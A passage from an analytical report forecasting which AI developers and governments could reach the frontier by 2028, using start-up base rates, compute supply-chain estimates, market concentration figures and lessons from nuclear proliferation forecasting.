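| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | Parent's money | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 (borderline) | Outside the top five |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Parent's money | 2026 | Fourth |

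Google and Meta are the incumbents that fell behind and recovered. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the neural-network design that nearly all of these models use. But ChatGPT caught the company unprepared in late 2022, and Google merged its two AI laboratories the following spring. Meta matched the leaders in mid-2024, disappointed users with Llama 4 in April 2025 and then reorganised its research under a new name. Both had chips, revenue and experienced staff throughout, so their recoveries are poor evidence about what a start-up can do.

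Several start-ups came close to the frontier and then dropped out. Inflection came close about four months before Microsoft hired most of its staff, and 01.AI stopped training very large models soon after its best result. Leonis Capital cites Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as evidence that a strong team keeps its value even when the company cannot continue alone, which limits investors' losses. These cases also mean that failed entrants often strengthen the incumbents.

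### From the table to a base rate

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. A natural one here is the share of start-ups that produced a model near the best within two years of their founding. Thinking Machines has until February 2027, so it doesn't count yet. Of the other 17 start-ups, seven succeeded: Inflection, xAI, Moonshot, 01.AI, Mistral, StepFun and DeepSeek.

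With so few cases, the raw fraction of successes can mislead badly. If three out of three start-ups had succeeded, it would imply that every future one will. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *s* successes in *n* attempts give an estimate of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The formula follows from assuming that, before seeing any cases, every success rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. The same assumption gives a range for the true rate.

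| Rule | Start-ups whose time is up | Successes | Laplace estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 17 | 7 | 42% | 24–61% |
| Within four years | 8 | 3 | 40% | 17–66% |
| Within two years, $1 billion raised by then | 7 | 4 | 56% | 29–81% |
| Within four years, $1 billion raised by then | 3 | 3 | 80% | 47–99% |

The success rate looks no higher after four years than after two because the two rows cover different groups of companies. Only start-ups founded by December 2022 have had four years. Counting younger start-ups that have already succeeded, but not those still trying, would inflate the rate.

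Anthropic also counts as a failure under the two-year cut-off, because it released Claude about two years and two months after its founding, although it had trained an early version in the summer of 2022. If unreleased models counted, the two-year estimate would rise to 47 percent. How strictly we judge the evidence matters more. Four of the seven successes are borderline, and without them the estimate falls to 21 percent.

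The billion-dollar bar seems to help, but some of the effect is circular, because Mistral passed $1 billion only in June 2024, four months after its first model near the best. Excluding it leaves three successes in six and an estimate of 50 percent. The bar would also exclude DeepSeek, which raised no outside money. A billion dollars no longer separates serious entrants from the rest. According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. The firm also counts 13 model developers in North America and Europe that have raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes one such round, nine months after the company's launch. Thinking Machines is in talks to raise at least another $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion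 or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, even though its first model was far behind.

The founding year makes the largest difference. One of the eight start-ups founded before 2023 succeeded within two years, compared with six of the seven founded in 2023 and neither of the two founded in 2024. The 2023 start-ups were unusually lucky. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year, so the frontier barely moved while they were catching up, and they could learn from published methods and the open-weight models that Meta was releasing. Because all seven benefited from the same conditions, their results are not independent, and the true uncertainty is wider than the ranges in the table.

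Today's entrants probably face worse odds. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, a post by tmychow apparently written in 2025, estimates that a leading training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion and need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion. It compares AI with chipmaking, where 26 companies could make 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s but only three could make 7-nanometre chips in 2020. The argument depends on performance continuing to rise with compute. Laboratories such as Flapping Airplanes are betting that it won't and looking for ways to train good models with far less data. For a start-up founded in 2026, a starting estimate of around 20 to 25 percent seems more sensible than 42 percent, before considering anything particular to the company.

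Even this estimate may be too high because of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be remembered. Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" that investors cite when asked whether a new team can reach the frontier. Their success proves that it is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. The table has a milder form of the same problem. Reka, Imbue, Magic and Poolside could reasonably be on it, and of these only Reka arguably got near the best within two years. Adding all four changes the count to eight in 21 and the estimate to 39 percent. tmychow writes of "the rise and fall of dozens of frontier AI labs". If another 20 failures have been forgotten, the estimate falls to 21 percent.

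Forecasters can reduce this bias by choosing the cases before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could take every general-purpose AI company in an old funding database, or every organisation that published a large language model in 2022, and find out what became of each.

### xAI, the fast case

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. He announced the company in July with a founding team of a dozen, several from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. In November, xAI introduced Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters that scored above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests.

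A December 2023 filing showed that xAI had raised only about $135 million of the $1 billion it was seeking, but in May 2024 it raised $6 billion. By then it was renting about 24,000 H100s from Oracle, according to Musk, and it used them to train Grok-2, which it released in August 2024. Before the release, an early version under another name ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo on Arena. Grok-2 was xAI's first clearly competitive model and came out 17 months after the company was founded.

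Meanwhile xAI was building its own data centre, Colossus, in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The company says it installed 100,000 H100s in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92, supplementing grid power with on-site gas turbines. The first 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. xAI raised another $6 billion in December 2024, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which it said had used ten times the compute of Grok-2. Grok 3 immediately ranked first on Arena. Reaching first place had taken xAI 23 months from its incorporation and about $12 billion.

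Musk could put in his own money, reach investors who had already made fortunes with him and draw on engineers from Tesla and SpaceX who were used to building factories fast. He also owned X, whose hundreds of millions of users gave Grok an audience from the first day. Few founders have any of these advantages, so xAI is good evidence of how quickly a newcomer can catch up but weak evidence of how long it usually takes. Catching up quickly has not secured xAI's position. It was second on the Arena in March 2026, but its place among the top five companies on the Artificial Analysis index is now borderline.

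### How long followers take

Before most of these start-ups existed, Ben Cottier examined how quickly other developers had matched OpenAI's GPT-3. His *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, presents case studies of nine models, including GPT-3 itself. Two were clearly weaker, so only seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a text-predicting model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP.

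In December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Outsiders learned of it only a year later, so anyone relying on publications would have measured a lag of 19 months. An openly available equivalent took 23 months, until Meta, which had set out to copy GPT-3, released OPT-175B in May 2022. Researchers still had to apply for access to the largest version.

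Cottier concluded that compute had been the main barrier to copying GPT-3, followed by expertise. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta spent about $6 million on its copy, partly because it had much more efficient chips. A larger budget could make up for some lack of skill. A team with a total compute budget of about $2 million would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, a team could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with two years' combined experience training large models would have been enough.

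DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers. Cottier thinks they were held back because they did not realise how useful GPT-3-like models would be and how predictably they improved with size, which this report counts as a lack of intent. He was also 85 percent confident that no academic group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly produced such a model alone in those two years, so forecasters who list a state project as a candidate have reason to look for the company behind it.

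The study also provides a base rate for staying at the frontier. By the spring of 2022, the developers that had followed OpenAI in building GPT-3-like models included Google and DeepMind, Meta, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, Baidu and Inspur in China, and Microsoft and Nvidia working together. Of these, only Meta and Google, which has since merged with DeepMind, are among the top five companies today.

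Followers have become much faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. These figures are not strictly comparable with Cottier's, because he timed the first success at matching one particular model, whereas Epoch AI averages the gap between the best models of two groups as both improve. Still, the drop from 23 months to four is too large to be only a change of method. Better published techniques, cheaper chips and distillation all probably contributed, though a newcomer can rely on distillation only while the leaders' outputs stay accessible.

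### How concentrated the field is

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

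Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, based on how many models each produced, which is equivalent to about 20 equal developers. Measured by use through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, the index was 1,149 in July 2026, equivalent to about nine equal developers. Grouping the models by country gives 5,539 for 2026 up to July, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries, although that figure covers only 23 models.

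The low company-level figures probably understate how concentrated frontier development is. Counting models gives a developer credit for releasing many of them, however far they are behind the best, and OpenRouter's customers often choose a cheaper model over a better one. The same calculation applied to the compute that the five American developers used at the end of 2025 gives about 2,200, equivalent to between four and five equal developers. That figure overstates the concentration because it leaves out all other developers. Even so, if a forecaster's probabilities for 2028 add up to 15 frontier developers, some of them are probably too high, unless followers can keep matching the leaders with a small fraction of their compute.

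## Estimating technical capability from the supply chain

Compute is the easiest part of technical capability to forecast, because only a few factories make AI chips and large data centres take years to build. To estimate which developers could train a frontier model, the forecaster works out how much compute such a model will need at the target date, how many AI chips the world will have by then, which developers will get them, and how large a training run each developer could carry out.

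The best-known worked example is Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. It projected the world's AI compute to December 2027 and each main developer's share of it. We can now compare its figures for the end of 2025 with independent estimates.

### How much compute a frontier model will need

Under the criterion proposed earlier, a developer counts as frontier if its model matches, by the end of 2028, the best model released by the end of 2027, so forecasting requires an estimate of that reference model's training compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and projects that this will continue until 2030. If the largest run in mid-2025 was Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two and a half more years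 at that rate give 1.6 to 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's forecast of model counts put the first 10²⁸ FLOP run later, in 2028. A reasonable working figure is 10²⁸ FLOP.

A follower needs less compute because better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, according to research cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Over a year that is a factor of 2.8, so matching the reference model a year late takes about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the follower needs about a million H100-equivalents for 100 days. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which puts the requirement between 0.55 and 1.6 million.

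A poorer developer can't simply make up for having a quarter of the chips by training for a year. Epoch AI points out that a very long run risks being overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods, and it expects runs to stay at a few months.

### How many chips the factories can make

Chipmakers print a processor's circuits on silicon wafers, then use advanced packaging to join the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data quickly. A processor is useless without its memory or packaging, so the stage with the least capacity limits yearly output.

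In Dean's forecast, another stage of production was a tighter limit than printing the circuits. He estimated that the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese chipmaker, processed about 2.5 million wafers in 2023. Each wafer had room for 28 working chips the size of an H100, for a total of 70 million, and AI accounted for about 2 million of these. Dean expected AI to need 25 million in 2027, or 36 percent of the 2023 capacity.

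Packaging and memory were tighter. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean guessed that the company would beat its plan and double capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package, which gives about 1.65. He made the same adjustments for memory, where SK Hynix also projected growth of 1.6 times a year. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his estimate is close to the companies' projections. He also expected chips of a given size to improve 1.35 times a year, so the supply of new compute would grow about 2.2 times a year.

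Akimitsu measures how few companies control these stages. On the concentration index introduced earlier, cloud computing scores 1,410 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because one company does about 90 percent of it. This concentration makes forecasting easier, since there are only a handful of suppliers to follow. But a fire or a blockade in Taiwan would delay nearly every developer at once, so forecasters should not treat developers' chances of reaching the frontier as independent.

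The table sets Dean's totals beside Epoch AI's estimates, all in H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Dean: made that year | Dean: total stock | Epoch AI: total stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million | About 7 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | 40–60 million, if growth is two- to threefold |
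| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million | No estimate |

The figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also reports that the stock tripled that year, so the 2024 figure is the 2025 stock divided by three. Dean's forecast of 18 million was good, but partly by luck. His starting figure was too high and he expected the stock to little more than double in 2025, and the two errors offset each other. Recent shipments suggest that growth has stayed faster than he assumed, in which case his total for the end of 2026 is too low. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. A year of shipments at that rate would be almost a third of what Dean expected from the whole industry in 2026.

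### Who gets the chips

Dean allocated chips based on buyers' announced spending. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. He assumed that 70 percent would go to servers and that each H100-equivalent would cost about $23,000, which gives 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI starts instead from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

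Dean's shortcut worked fairly well for companies with an established business. Adding his figures for 2025 purchases to those for 2024 stocks gives Google about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 million. The same sum gives Meta 2.7 million, compared with 2.3 million. But Dean assumed xAI would spend the $30 billion it had talked about, which gives it 1.5 million, well over twice the 615,000 that Epoch AI thinks it was using. Forecasters should probably discount announcements from companies that still have to raise the money.

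Dean estimated that in December 2027 Microsoft, Google and Amazon would each have 18 percent of the world's chips, Meta and xAI 9 percent each, and China's four largest technology companies 8 percent together. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a forecaster has to estimate their fleets separately.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its power use. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. One megawatt can therefore power 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix and arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it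 divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by plausible rental prices, which gave 1.64 million.

The two methods agree less well for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the chips that Amazon and Google design themselves. OpenAI also had an interest in how Anthropic looked to investors. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is therefore wide, at 0.84 to 1.72 million.

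The spending method also gives a rough estimate for 2026. OpenAI's $50 billion commitment would rent an average of 2.3 to 3.8 million H100-equivalents through the year at $1.50 to $2.50 an hour each, the range Epoch AI used for Anthropic's prices in 2024. Dean expected the leading developer to average 4 million for only $30 billion. He seems to have been roughly right about the quantity of compute but to have expected much too low a price. The same calculation for Anthropic's third quarter, when it spent almost $10 billion, gives 1.8 to 3.0 million. Prices per unit of compute have tended to fall as chips improve, so the upper halves of these ranges are more likely.

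### What is left for a training run

Developers can't train models on chips that are answering customers' requests. For the leading developer in 2025, Dean estimates that 30 percent of compute goes to serving customers, 40 percent to training runs and 20 percent to generating synthetic training data. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers takes about half of OpenAI's compute that year.

There is reason to expect developers to split their compute fairly evenly between training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that a developer can use about a tenth as much of one kind and ten times as much of the other and get equally good answers. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for serving customers could therefore use 10 for each, cutting its total from 101 to 20. Extreme splits waste money, so a forecaster who doesn't know a company's internal budget can assume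 an even split without much error.

If half of the remainder goes to the largest run, that run gets a quarter of the fleet. Epoch AI's figures give a similar share. They put a frontier training run at about 2.5 percent of the world's installed compute, which at the end of 2025 would have been 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 23 percent of OpenAI's fleet. The next table assumes that the largest run uses a quarter of the fleet for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The 2025 column uses Epoch AI's fleet figures, and the others use Dean's forecast of each developer's share of the world's compute.

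| Developer | Largest run, end of 2025 | Dean's share, December 2027 | Largest run, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 16% | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| SpaceXAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 12% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Anthropic | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 11% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Meta | 9 × 10²⁶ | 6% | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| China, all developers | Unknown | 12% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

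All five American developers exceed the 3.5 × 10²⁷ that a follower would need, and this holds under some more pessimistic assumptions. Dean assumed that Google would devote 90 percent of its compute to frontier AI and Meta 80 percent, whereas Epoch AI's first guess for the end of 2025 is about half for each. At half, Google still exceeds the threshold easily, and Meta does so narrowly. Dean also gives xAI 9 percent of the world's compute in one place and 12 percent in another, but either share is enough.

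China's capability is harder to estimate. Dean expected the government to merge its companies' work into a single national effort by 2027. As of December 2026, the companies still train separate models. If six Chinese developers divided the compute equally, each could manage a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, half of what the calculation requires.

Dean's own estimates of training runs are larger. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, he multiplied a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the leader's 9 percent share and by the 40 percent of its compute that goes to training. The resulting 650,000 chips, running for eight months at 30 percent of peak performance, perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders can't check this estimate because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training compute. The estimate is probably too high, because Dean allowed only 4 percent of OpenAI's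 2024 compute for experiments, far less than Epoch AI's estimates imply.

Electricity demand provides a check on these numbers. Dean's forecast implies that AI data centres will need about 60 gigawatts worldwide in December 2027. About 50 of those would be in the United States, or around 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. He expected the leading developer to use 10 gigawatts, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of the world's AI hardware at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Dean's forecast is therefore possible on a national scale, but it requires several times as much power as the industry was using in January.

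The check is more useful for a single candidate. A million H100-equivalents would need about 1.1 gigawatts at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, or 0.55 gigawatts at the efficiency Dean expects in 2027. A developer that plans to train on its own chips in 2028 must already be building on that scale, and construction sites, grid connections and gas turbines are hard to hide. A developer that plans to rent needs a signed contract. If a forecaster can find neither construction nor a contract by mid-2027, the probability should fall sharply.

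### Many companies have the means

The leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use about a quarter of it, and Epoch AI estimates that the labs inside Google and Meta use only about another 15 percent. Much of the rest probably goes to weaker language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for video, biology and robotics.

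The five largest American owners of AI computing capacity increased their share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, Epoch AI finds. Three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, have no model among the best, and together they own about 7 million H100-equivalents. They rent much of this to OpenAI and Anthropic, but about 4 million would remain even if those two companies rented all the capacity they use from these three. These figures leave out the chips that Microsoft designs for itself.

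The compute needed to reach the frontier also falls as a share of world supply. A million H100-equivalents was about 6 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If Dean's total for 2027 is right, it will be 1 percent. Renting that many for 100 days at $2 an hour costs about $4.8 billion, which dozens of companies and governments could pay. A list of every organisation with the means would be many times longer than the actual set of frontier developers, and most of those organisations would never try, so compute is best used to rule candidates out.

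Newcomers may find fewer chips to rent by 2028. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two leaders with a combined 20 percent share kept outgrowing the world's stock at this rate, they would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Dean also expected the share used by everyone else in the United States to fall from 23 to 11 percent by 2027. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

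Capacity can also move between developers within weeks. This spring, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI for as much as $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half the compute xAI had a few months earlier. A January forecast based on chip ownership would have wrongly credited that capacity to xAI.

### What loosens the link between compute and performance

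The supply-chain method predicts that Chinese developers should be further behind than they are. They trail the leader by seven months on average, and after that long, algorithmic progress alone would let a developer match the leader with about 55 percent of the leader's compute. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 all Chinese developers together used about 3 percent of the world's AI compute for advanced general-purpose AI, when OpenAI alone had 5 percent. Unless one Chinese company had nearly all of that 3 percent, something besides algorithmic progress was helping, and chips that outsiders failed to count can only be part of the explanation.

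Distillation is the most disputed candidate. It takes little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 million of a stronger model's answers, averaging 2,000 tokens (fragments of text), and trains a model with a trillion active parameters to reproduce them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which ten thousand H100s could do in about eight hours. The stronger model's developer has already done the expensive work of finding out which answers are good. The distilling developer still has to pre-train a capable model of its own first.

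In February 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its Claude models and training their own models on the results, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic competes with all three and has pressed for tighter rules on Chinese AI, so it has an interest in the claim. Even if the accusation is accurate, it doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. The tighter defences at OpenAI and Anthropic offer a better test. If distillation was the main reason Chinese models stayed close to American ones, their lag should grow noticeably in 2027. But American chip restrictions will also be taking effect, which will make the cause hard to isolate.

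Performance on different tasks is a weaker clue. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models, which now come mostly from China, trail the best closed ones by about four months on general tests but by six to seven on cyber tasks. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found a large gap when they examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 was given 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software and never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

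The lag may exist because commercial models refuse most requests to write working attacks, so a distiller can't collect the answers. But the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which customers could not do, and a lag on one kind of task may have many causes. The four-month figure is the relevant one for a forecast that uses a general index.

Open-weight models help followers more directly, because followers can study their design, use them to generate training data or train them further. Some companies skip training altogether. Axios reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI sells Fugu Ultra, a system that passes each request to one of several publicly available models. According to Axios, Sakana claims the system performs as well as Anthropic's Mythos. Even if that is true, Sakana isn't a frontier developer in the sense used here, because it depends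 on other companies to train the models. A forecaster who looked only at test scores could easily mistake it for a frontier developer.

Know-how also moves when people change jobs. This matters most for companies with plenty of compute but poor models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) attributes Meta's difficulties partly to a lack of leading researchers. Meta evidently agreed, since Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. A year later the company ranked fourth. A lack of talent may have been holding Meta back, but Zuckerberg also promised the new laboratory far more compute, so we can't separate the effect of hiring from that of compute.

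Public data on staff are much worse than public data on chips, but a forecaster can still ask whether a candidate employs a few dozen people who have worked on a large training run. If it doesn't, the compute estimate is little help in predicting what it could build within two years.

### Could middle powers pool enough?

Governments outside the United States and China have some of each ingredient, and people disagree about whether that is enough. The *Blueprint*, which came out in November 2025 through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It concedes that no middle power could sustain a frontier programme alone, but argues that a group of them could reach the frontier together, because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many countries use it.

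Their compute would come largely from Europe. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were as powerful as a GB200, the five sites would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Training a single model together for 100 days, they could perform 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a little more than the 3.5 × 10²⁷ that a follower needs. A quarter of the chips, the usual share for a commercial developer, would provide only 1.1 × 10²⁷. A public project has fewer customers to serve and could use more than a quarter, but the governments paying for the sites will also want them for other work. The plan is therefore feasible only if the sites are ready on time and the members agree to give one model priority.

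The *Blueprint* may underestimate the cost. It extends past growth from Grok 4 and the cluster that trained Grok 3 to project that, in 2028, the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Anthropic now spends $20.6 billion on compute roughly every six months. The post by tymchow cited earlier estimated that a leading data centre in 2028 would cost $152 billion or more. The *Blueprint* warns that its method has significant limitations. Its map of the world's compute is also incomplete. The map counts 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the whole United States in October 2025, fewer than Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI alone two months later.

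The *Blueprint* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that bridge powers, its term for these middle-sized countries, could "call home" many of them. But the figure includes anyone born in such a country, even a Canadian or French researcher who has spent ten years at a Californian laboratory, and it doesn't show that these researchers would return. Citation counts also reflect past academic work more than recent experience of large training runs.

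Woodward and Rogoyski are much more sceptical. In a draft paper released in August 2026 without peer review, they conclude that no state outside the United States and China "is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability". They cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and export conditions.

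Saudi Arabia plans 2.2 gigawatts of data centres, and the Emirates have an agreement for a 5-gigawatt campus. Either could power well over a million H100-equivalents, so electricity doesn't explain the Gulf states' position. It is harder to tell who will use the chips and whether the US government would allow a rival model to be trained on them. Dependence on American policy is also a weakness of the *Blueprint*, which assumes in a footnote that its members can keep buying American hardware.

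The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Woodward and Rogoyski write about national programmes and recommend pooled regional capability as one part of a wider strategy. They also accept that a determined state can always build last year's model, which they regard as second best. That model would meet, or very nearly meet, a criterion that allows a lag of one year. The remaining dispute is whether a group of governments can act like a determined state by choosing one site, hiring a team at market salaries and committing most of its chips to a single run. Airbus and CERN, two of the precedents in the *Blueprint*, did concentrate resources, but neither had to catch a competitor whose costs were more than doubling every year. A probability of a few percent seems about right for December 2028, since the gigafactories are due only in 2027. Over ten years it should be higher, because chips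 will be cheaper and governments will have had time to hire.

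## Judging intent and how much weight it deserves

Dozens of companies and governments could pay for a frontier training run, but most will never attempt one. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation had a similar problem, because many more states could build a bomb than wanted one. Their record begins in the 1940s, and governments have declassified much of it. No other effort to forecast who will build a powerful technology is as well documented.

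### What the nuclear forecasters got wrong

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, a survey for the Brookings Institution, compared six decades of American intelligence estimates and academic forecasts with what happened. Forecasters generally expected far more nuclear states than emerged, and independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Yusuf attributes part of the early error to a belief that technology drove the spread of the bomb, when intent mattered more. Every state that eventually built a weapon had been on at least one forecaster's list of suspects, but forecasters usually got the dates wrong.

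A forecast that names every future nuclear state is less impressive if its list is long. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, ranked countries mostly by their technology and industry. It named 12 that could make a few plutonium weapons within five years and 14 more that lacked either trained staff or money. Of these 26, only France, China, India and South Africa ever built a weapon. The list left out Israel, which most historians think had the bomb by the end of the 1960s.

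The best-known wrong date is for the first Soviet atomic test. In 1948 American analysts put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. They repeated this estimate in August 1949, five days before the test. Nobody doubted that Stalin wanted a bomb, but the analysts misjudged Soviet technical capability and did not allow for how much Soviet spies had learned from the American project.

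Yusuf also writes that the estimates "completely missed" China's progress, but his own evidence only partly supports this. In 1957 the analysts put China in the lowest tier of candidates. In 1960 they predicted a test between 1962 and 1964, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. But in 1962, after Soviet aid had slowed, they wrote that the test might come several years later than 1963, and they did not admit how ambitious the programme was until the middle of 1963. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used highly enriched uranium, which the CIA thought would not be ready before 1966. The analysts abandoned an accurate 1960 forecast because a foreign supplier had withdrawn. Forecasters who lower the chances of Z.AI or Moonshot because of American chip controls could make the same mistake.

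In February 1963, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy in a memorandum that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. He rated China high, Israel moderate to high, West Germany moderate and the other five low or unclear. Of the eight, only China and Israel, the two he rated highest, had the bomb within ten years. He also rated Egypt moderate to high, and it never built one. His ratings did worse over a longer period, since India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built weapons a few years after that. A month after receiving the memorandum, Kennedy told the press that there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s, and he said nothing about motives.

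Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, separated means from intent more carefully in 1962. The table compares their judgements with what the countries later did.

| Country | Could build a bomb by | Position in 1962 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1957 | Hostile to a national force | No weapon |
| India | 1963–65 | Creating an option, though opinion was hostile | Tested in 1974 |
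| China | 1963–65 | Unclear | Tested in 1964 |
| West Germany | 1965 | Sought an arrangement with allies | No weapon |
| Italy | 1966 | Allied arrangements only | No weapon |
| Japan | 1966 | Hostile | No weapon |
| Israel | 1968–71 | Creating an option | Undeclared weapons by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 1969 | Hostile, but in dispute | No weapon |
| Switzerland | 1970 | Hostile, but in dispute | No weapon |
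| Australia | 1971 | Uncertain | No weapon |

Beaton and Maddox classed the national mood as nuclear in China and West Germany and as non-nuclear everywhere else, so a forecaster who relied on mood would have expected a West German bomb and missed India's and Israel's. India and Israel were the only countries listed as building facilities that would let them make a bomb later. Three successes are too few to prove a rule, and it is easier to pick out the most predictive column in hindsight. Still, what governments were funding predicted their behaviour better than the national mood did.

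Beaton later became less measured. In 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, he thought there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. Many commentators reacted similarly to DeepSeek in early 2025.

Forecasters made the same mistake about numbers of weapons. In 1957 American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. Soviet factories could probably have made many more, but the government chose not to order them.

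### How the analysts improved

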